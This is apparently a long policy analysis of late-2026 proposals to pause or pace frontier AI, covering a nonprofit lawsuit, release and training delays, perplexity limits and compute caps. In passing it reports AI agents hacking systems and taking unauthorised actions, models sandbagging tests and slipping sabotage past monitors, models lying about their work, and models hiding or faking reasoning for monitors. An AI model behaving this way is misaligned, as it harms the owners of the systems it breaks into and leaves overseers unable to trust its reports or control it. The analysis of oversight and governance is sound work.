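Four nonprofits have tried to get a freeze without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. It alleges that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits also claim that they have had to divert resources from their other work to deal with the threat.

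The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also list attacks and intrusions since July, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The case is only beginning, and although this evidence makes the risk easier to establish, it does not settle whether a state judge may halt an industry's research under a law about business practices.

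According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want an order that would bar the defendants from developing or deploying systems more capable than any they had on the day of the complaint. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The second restriction is close to Amodei's aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement, but the first goes well beyond anything he has proposed.

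The new limit also differs from the 2023 ceiling, GPT-4, which applied to all labs and left weaker ones room to catch up. If the court applies the new limit to each company separately, every defendant would stay where it was on 12 November, and the leader would keep its lead. Companies that the plaintiffs did not sue, including every Chinese lab, could continue development. A judge would also have to decide how to compare models that are good at different things, and whether an unreleased model counts among a company's most capable systems. Labs may well have an interest in arguing that unreleased models count.

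In September Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, stopped short of endorsing the Sanders–Casar ban and told Roll Call that he favoured "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later his organisation joined a lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development. The two positions are compatible, because a court can lift an injunction more easily than Congress can repeal a permanent ban, but they show how far some moderate critics moved that autumn. Eight states made narrower demands when they sued OpenAI in October over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. Claims Journal reports that they want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. Amodei would instead pace the development of such models.

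### The proposals side by side

The table puts the five questions to the main proposals, with the two essays at the bottom.

| Proposal | What stops or slows | For how long | What allows work to go on | Who checks | What if others do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period | Nobody named | Governments impose a moratorium |
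| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Nobody named | No answer |
| 2025 draft treaty | Training above a computing limit; research towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | A judgement that the danger has passed | Inspectors who track chips and their use | It needs the United States and China to take part |
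| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Permanently for the first, temporarily for the second | Federal rules and a review process | A new federal department | Export controls while the US seeks agreements |
| November 2026 lawsuit | Systems more capable than the defendants' best at filing; autonomous AI research into them | As long as the order stands | A change in the order | The court | It binds only the defendants |
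| September essay | The improvement of capabilities | No period | "Adequate time" for safety work | Embedded evaluators | Limits on progress wait for coordination |
| November essay | Anthropic's next pretraining run; new models' use in capabilities research | Six weeks for the run; 14 days for new models, or 60 to 90 under the proposed law | The end of the wait, unless the government blocks the work | Evaluators and government-approved testers | The law would bind US labs |

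The power in the last row brings Amodei closer to his critics than his language suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that the government should be able to block commercial releases, as well as training and deployment inside a lab, when they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wanted a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. A government with that power could stop a particular project for as long as it judged the risk unacceptable.

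The remaining difference is what happens by default. A moratorium stops a lab from proceeding until someone gives permission, while Amodei's law lets a lab proceed unless someone objects, once it has done its assessments and tests and served its waiting period. Both rules should lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. But when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, which is common today, the moratorium stops the work and Amodei's law lets it continue. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who wants a pause, supports the blocking power for lack of anything better, but he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for regulators to avoid contested judgement calls.

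The older proposals were also firmer about who should choose the default. The 2023 pause letter said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Karpf shares that view, and Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Amodei's proposals for legislation partly address this complaint, but Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay do not, because Anthropic set both.

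### What extra time is for

Amodei's main argument against the 2023 letter is that extra time would have been less useful then than it is now. He wrote in September that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He compared working on alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in complicated ways, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well.

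Amodei's argument has some merit, because a researcher who wants to know why a swarm of agents attacks a stranger's servers needs agents that can do it. But researchers learned more from weak models than the comparison suggests, just as biologists learned a good deal of genetics from bacteria. In October 2023 Anthropic's own researchers published a method for picking out interpretable features inside a very small language model, and by May 2024 they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. His argument is stronger if he means that deception and loss of control were hard to study in 2023 than if he means that there was little alignment research to do at all.

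The letter also contains an answer to his question, mostly involving work other than alignment experiments. The signers wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to set up regulators, track large stores of computing power, fund safety research and settle who is liable for harm. Such work depends more on civil servants, laws and budgets than on having a misbehaving model.

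A delay can give alignment researchers more time with the models of the day, and governments more time before models become dangerous. Suppose that models will eventually reach a dangerous level, and that labs delay for six months at the 2023 level. Alignment researchers get six more months with the 2023 models but no extra time with those of 2026. If the labs do not catch up afterwards, models also reach the dangerous level six months later, and governments gain that time whether the delay comes at the 2023 level or the 2026 level. Amodei's argument favours a late delay for alignment research. For institutions, an early month of delay is worth at least as much as a late one, and more if the institution takes years to build.

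*Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for powerful AI, assumes that the capacity to govern well takes a long time to build, so waiting for uncertainty to clear may leave too little time to prepare. Amodei has conceded much of this point. In June 2026 he worried that early policy measures were at least a year out of step with AI's progress, and in the September essay he counted more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. By the same reasoning, more time for deliberation would also have been a benefit in 2023.

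Governments might not have used the time a pause gave them. Three and a half years passed between the letter and the September essay, seven times the length of the proposed pause, and Congress still had done little about AI. Another six months alone would probably not have changed that. A formal pause might have created a deadline, or it might have ended before Congress acted. The lead-time argument is stronger as a reason to start building institutions early than as a reason to stop training. Someone who expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, which is a premise of *Radical Optionality*, can accept the argument without wanting a pause.

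A second reply to Amodei is about whether to pause now. If AI is heading towards a level at which it could escape human control, slowing down helps only if someone solves that problem before AI gets there. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that high confidence in aligning superintelligent AI is only a year or two away, even with AI helping to do the research. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal. He expects the slowdown to need many years. If the negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have development resume as slowly as the race allowed.

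Neither Amodei nor Altman can point to a measurement that would settle how far off alignment is. That uncertainty is a reason to set some kind of capability ceiling, since a lab that slows down without one will eventually reach the dangerous level even if alignment research has failed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed in a given country or in the world. By that definition, a pause is one way of pacing, and the sharp contrast Amodei and Altman draw between the two disappears. The blocking power Amodei proposes could also serve as a ceiling, but only if the law specified in advance which risks a regulator should treat as unacceptable.

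Besides questioning whether a stop is feasible, Amodei objects to delaying AI's benefits. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, people will die in each year of delay who could have been saved. Advocates of a pause can answer that people would keep the models they already have. The 2023 letter looked forward to a long "AI summer" of enjoying existing systems, and Casar, who also hopes for medical breakthroughs, stressed that his bill would not pause all AI. But that answer does not cover cures that need better models, and an honest case for a long moratorium has to accept that loss in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

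The strongest objection to the 2023 letter, made by people who want more than it asked for, is that a fixed-length pause ends whether or not anyone has solved the problems that prompted it. If the labs had stopped in March 2023, they could have started again that September with more chips, better methods and no agreed protocol. Amodei's waiting period has the same fault on a smaller scale, although he would let an agency lengthen it substantially.

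Conditions avoid this fault but create other problems. Scientists may never broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, in which case the 2025 prohibition would be permanent, and a small group of dissenters could keep it in place. Sanders and Casar's temporary pause has the opposite problem, because it could end as soon as an agency published its rules. A workable condition would have to describe evidence that a lab could produce and an outsider could reject. OpenAI's pause this autumn came close to having such a condition, but the company kept the right to decide when it had been met.

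## Delaying the release of finished models

A lab that wants to slow down without changing its research can finish a model and then withhold it from everyone outside the lab, or from all but a few chosen users. Anthropic and OpenAI each did this more than once in 2026. Delaying release is the least demanding measure for a lab, because the lab loses some revenue for a while but keeps the model and everything it learned by building it.

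### What a delay prevents

Once a model is public, anyone can try to misuse it, for example to break into a hospital's computers. Customers also run it as an agent on millions of tasks, so an error that occurs once in ten thousand will happen many times a day. A release delay postpones both kinds of harm. The lab can use the time to improve its safeguards, and people who defend computer systems can repair flaws before attackers get a better tool for finding them.

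Delaying a model's release does not stop a thief from copying the weights off the lab's servers, or the lab's staff from using the model to help build the next one. It also does not keep the model under control inside the lab. One of the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported two incidents at Anthropic that same summer. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

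OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers contain the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Before and during internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour. Protection against misuse by the public comes last, and it is the only safeguard a lab can put off by not releasing the model.

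A release delay might even speed up research. Serving a frontier model to customers takes many chips, and a lab that holds the model back can use those chips to develop its next model.

### Mythos and the filtered release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software. The company said it limited access because the model's hacking ability had leapt. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

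On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic considered the version without those safeguards, Mythos 5, too great a cyber risk to release to the public, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The public thus got most of the model's abilities, while the safeguards restricted access to the dangerous ones. The center warned that if users could easily trick Fable into bypassing its safeguards, it might pose risks serious enough to prompt government intervention.

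*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Only two months passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5. Both figures could be right if Anthropic had finished the model by early February, and its research staff were certainly using it in March. To measure a release delay, outsiders need to know when the lab finished the model, and they usually have to trust the lab for that date.

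### Two OpenAI models

OpenAI's August delay followed a rule the company had already written. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

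On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman, who did not describe this as pacing, said that OpenAI was working hard to get Astra to the public, that keeping the best models in a few hands was a poor strategy, and that he hoped the wait would be short, according to IT之家's *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026).

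OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and presented some of the company's evidence that release was safe. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises and, as bait, left surrounding systems they could break into instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Even so, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

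Other results were less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors too. OpenAI judged that it had met its own condition for release, even though monitoring the model's reasoning, one of the safeguards it relied on, had become less reliable.

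Later in September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of how the model behaved. The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done.

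Beaumont called this a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model at all. The company in effect skipped a version, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a better model.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, a problem similar to one of GPT-6.1's faults. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool that substantially reduced these omissions. Unless the company publishes its pass marks, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI lowered that standard.

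### Anthropic's open-ended pause

In its latest delay, Anthropic has paused the general release of all its new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which has pushed back some launches. Amodei disclosed the pause and its effect on launches in the November essay, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Misuse classifiers are programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material. This pause is separate from the six-week pretraining delay.

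The condition makes sense, because Anthropic needs filters of this kind to sell a powerful model without also selling its most dangerous abilities. But "improve" is so vague that a small gain could satisfy the condition, or no gain ever could, and Anthropic judges its own classifiers. The condition also covers only misuse. Better classifiers would not fix a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions, so Anthropic needs a separate test for that problem.

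Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and the essay covered much more than the pause, but the jump does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any lab that delays a release.

### What the labs released after the September essay

AI labs continued to release new models. In reporting that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Gangwar noted that the company had released two other models the week before. The day after shelving it, OpenAI (2026) added a section on a new line of always-on agents called dots to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists another launch in November. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, wrote in *Google continues to accelerate its release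 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, five points more than GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Gangwar |
| 29 September | OpenAI | dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra (date of the system card entry) | OpenAI |
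| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users only | Artificial Analysis |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity work | OpenAI |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch AI |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis |

These releases broke no promise made in September, but they show that one cancelled launch is weak evidence of a company's overall pace. Anthropic's pause is harder to judge because Amodei announced it three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, and by early December too little time had passed for a gap in releases to show whether the company had slowed down.

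### The models that stay inside

Delaying a release widens the gap between the models the labs have and the ones the public can use. In August Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that came from an unreleased version of Claude.

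The faster AI improves, the further a given release delay puts public models behind a lab's internal ones. Suppose the public gets each model four months after the lab's staff do. When time horizons doubled every seven months, the staff's latest model could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the public's could. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it can handle tasks more than twice as long. Anyone who judges the frontier by public models will therefore underestimate it by more as progress speeds up.

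*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

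The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot speak for companies with thousands of staff. But the claim about hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI had published about Astra in September, and the Riemann proof makes it easy to believe the internal models are far ahead of the released ones.

The staff and researchers Mills describes have also debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. This is a strong objection. Keeping a model internal would remove most of the danger of criminal misuse, as long as nobody steals it, but a model that deceives the people overseeing it would still be close to the lab's code, its chips and the training of its successor. Internal-only models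 would also give very few people control of the most powerful AI, which was Altman's objection in August.

By the same reasoning, after Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, the model's safety still depended on how closely the company controlled its staff's use of it.

### Telling a safety delay from an ordinary one

Labs also hold models back because they are short of chips, because the product is unfinished or because a rival has just launched something better, and these delays can be mistaken for safety measures. The government causes some delays too. Under an executive order in early June, it asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow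 its next model’s release*).

Several signs help to identify a delay that a lab has chosen for safety's sake.

- The lab applies a rule that it published before it had the results. OpenAI's Critical threshold was such a rule. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed is harder to check, although the company did name the two tests on which the model had got worse.
- The condition for release is specific enough that the lab could fail to meet it. Anthropic's pause would pass this test if the company stated what share of dangerous requests its classifiers must catch, and how many attempts at trickery they must withstand.
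- The lab restricts its own use of the model too. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. If staff carry on using a model freely while customers wait, the lab is treating it as dangerous only in other people's hands.
- People work on the stated problem during the delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.
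- When the model comes out, the lab repeats the tests that caused the delay and publishes the results, including the bad ones. OpenAI's September documents on Astra did much of this. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the results to look for are those on the two tests that GPT-6.1 did worse on.

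## Delaying or limiting training and research

A lab can also slow down before it has a finished model, by starting the next training run later, making the run smaller, or giving its researchers less computing power for the experiments that lead up to it. These measures burden a lab more than delaying a release does, because its own staff also have to do without the model. Outsiders are also less able to notice them, because they don't know when a run was due to begin.

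### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation for moving Anthropic's next pretraining run from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

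Security is a good reason to delay pretraining. The weights exist from the first day, so a lab that tightens its defences halfway through has already left a valuable partial model exposed. Alignment is a less obvious reason, because much alignment work comes after pretraining, but a lab can still use the delay to choose its training data and prepare its tests.

Research continued during the delay. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. Chips waiting for the new run could serve customers, run experiments or give existing models more reinforcement learning. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post therefore asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the winter on the later stages anyway. Another commenter replied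 that someone inside would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle the question, but it could be settled with a plan for the November run that predates the decision to delay it and a log of how the chips were used instead.

The staff transfers may matter more than the delay. Rojas reports that the 100-plus technical employees now leaving capability work come from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the transferred staff include several of its most senior capabilities leads. The delay ends when the training run begins, but the transfers slow capability research for as long as the staff stay away from it. How much they slow it depends on how many colleagues remain and how much of the new work also makes models more capable.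 Teaching an agent to stay within its instructions, for example, also makes it a better product.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. His description is fair as a measure of Anthropic's commercial risk, but we cannot infer from it how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

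### Stopping after an incident

OpenAI stopped training in response to the Hugging Face break-in, well before its autumn pause. In the remarks that Axios reported, Altman did not say how long the stop lasted or which runs it covered. Anthropic also paused some training after its own agents misbehaved, according to Fortune (2026).

Stopping after an accident is sensible, but it doesn't prevent that accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that these temporary changes were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's November delay is an improvement by his standard because the company announced a length and a purpose without waiting for something to go wrong, though it is still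 one lab's decision about one run.

### Why six weeks might gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long such measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Its AI Futures Model simulates a leading lab over time. The model measures an AI's ability by its effective compute, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A lab can therefore make progress by buying chips or finding better methods. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments and labour from both people and AI.

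The results depend largely on assumptions about the feedback from recursive self-improvement and about diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement is harder to find. If the feedback outweighs the diminishing returns, progress accelerates sharply, which the group calls an intelligence explosion or takeoff.

The group reports its results as changes in the dates of two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. In August the AI Futures Project also used an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and each member was very unsure of their own estimate.

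Lifland reports that in this model, Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the same model, a 14-day waiting period that a lab keeps up throughout takeoff postpones them by weeks. These figures are medians of wide distributions, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

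The estimate is so low because experiments and work on better methods continue during the six weeks. The lab loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast and arrives *d* days late, the lab spends those *d* days on work that would have taken *d*/*s* days with the new model. It therefore falls behind by *d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With a six-week delay and a model that speeds up research by 6%, the loss is 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days.

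This simple formula leaves out most of what the group's model contains, but it shows how the loss depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the new model made research 50% faster, the loss would be 14 days. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, provides a rough check. If three generations of models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have sped up research by about 26%, and waiting six weeks for one of them would set research back about nine days. That is several times the group's estimate but much less than six weeks.

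Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining a larger role. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, postponing pretraining postpones the main source of new abilities, and two or three days looks too low. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that further training of other kinds might turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could then build even smarter AI. Nobody has shown which view is right, and the value of any limit on pretraining depends heavily on the answer.

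### Limiting the size of a run

A lab or regulator could also let training runs start on time but limit their size. The simplest limit is a maximum number of operations, as in the 2025 draft treaty, but it gradually weakens as methods improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member as saying that efficiency gains, rather than more computing power, appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

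Limiting computing power might not stop people from finding such gains. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. The computing power required for the more demanding innovations had doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. About half of the innovations could have appeared under a cap as low as the computing power used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

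Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, would limit the result of pretraining, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next token, the fragment of text it has to predict. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities (the log-perplexity), and raises *e* to that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. Better models have lower perplexity regardless of how they were improved, so a perplexity limit also covers gains in efficiency.

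*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms, as is usual. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is one of the few proposals from a lab that combine a limit with a condition for lifting it.

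Perplexity per token is hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two equally good models read the same phrase with a total log-uncertainty of 1.5, a lab that divides the phrase into two tokens averages 0.75 per token, while a lab that divides it into three averages 0.5 and appears much closer to the limit. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this particular distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the labs.

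Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A lab could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text would be infinite, even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they may miss subtler ones. A lab might also change its training method for legitimate reasons and make the score meaningless. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

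### Capping the computing power spent on research

The AI Futures Project prefers a research compute cap, which limits the share of a lab's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to set up something more durable.

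The proposal gives an example of how a lab might reallocate its chips. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. The second column shows a looser cap than 15%.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
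| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap is easier for a company to accept than a pause because the lab does not have to switch anything off, and the chips it moves to customers earn money. In August the group had instead suggested minimums for other uses, with labs devoting at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to a pause.

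To apply a cap, a lab would first log the owner, duration and chip type of every job run on its chips. It would convert the chip time into a common unit, such as an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs. Work with any positive effect on capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. That includes training more capable models, experimenting with methods and data, preparing training data, and running AI agents to help with any of these.

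In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest that the lab publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, for a third-party auditor to verify. Each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the lab had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen would eventually like these figures to appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement would carry liability.

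A lab could evade the cap in several ways.

- It could run forbidden work on chips that it left out of the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this threatens almost any limit on research, including a delay before staff may use a new model.
- It could pay another company to generate training data or run reinforcement learning, then buy the results. The August proposal would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data.
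- It could train on what its models produce for customers. The example table counts such work as capabilities research for this reason.
- It could label capabilities research as safety research. The August proposal answers this by requiring labs to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that rivals would share any gain in capability.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their accounting would not withstand determined cheating. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of the lab's total computing power, a lab that reported 15% might really be using 21%. A lab's researchers might also misclassify work without meaning to deceive, because a limit gives everyone a reason to see a borderline project as safety work.

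A more basic limitation is that a percentage cap allows the absolute amount to grow. If a lab's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of its total after about 16 months would equal 66% of today's total. The August proposal adds that a constant percentage provides most of the extra time while capabilities are relatively low, although the group would most like that time late in takeoff, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety. A regulator could lower the percentage as models improve, but a lab that had planned its business around a fixed share would resist.

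Estimates of the effect also depend on how much progress comes from chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) infer from the trends of 2019 to 2025 that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore lengthen the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 months to 7.2 at the latest pace. But their model rules out a runaway in which better methods alone drive faster and faster progress, which is the AI Futures Project's main worry. And if efficiency explains much of the recent acceleration, as the METR staff member believes, that proportion may no longer hold.

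The AI Futures Project would take computing power away from capabilities research, but a lab could also free up computing power for safety research by serving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compared the two sources in an economic model. Taking computing power from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits of better models, while taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. When developing AI at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, a plan that took computing power from customers and did most of its safety work early reduced the chance to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

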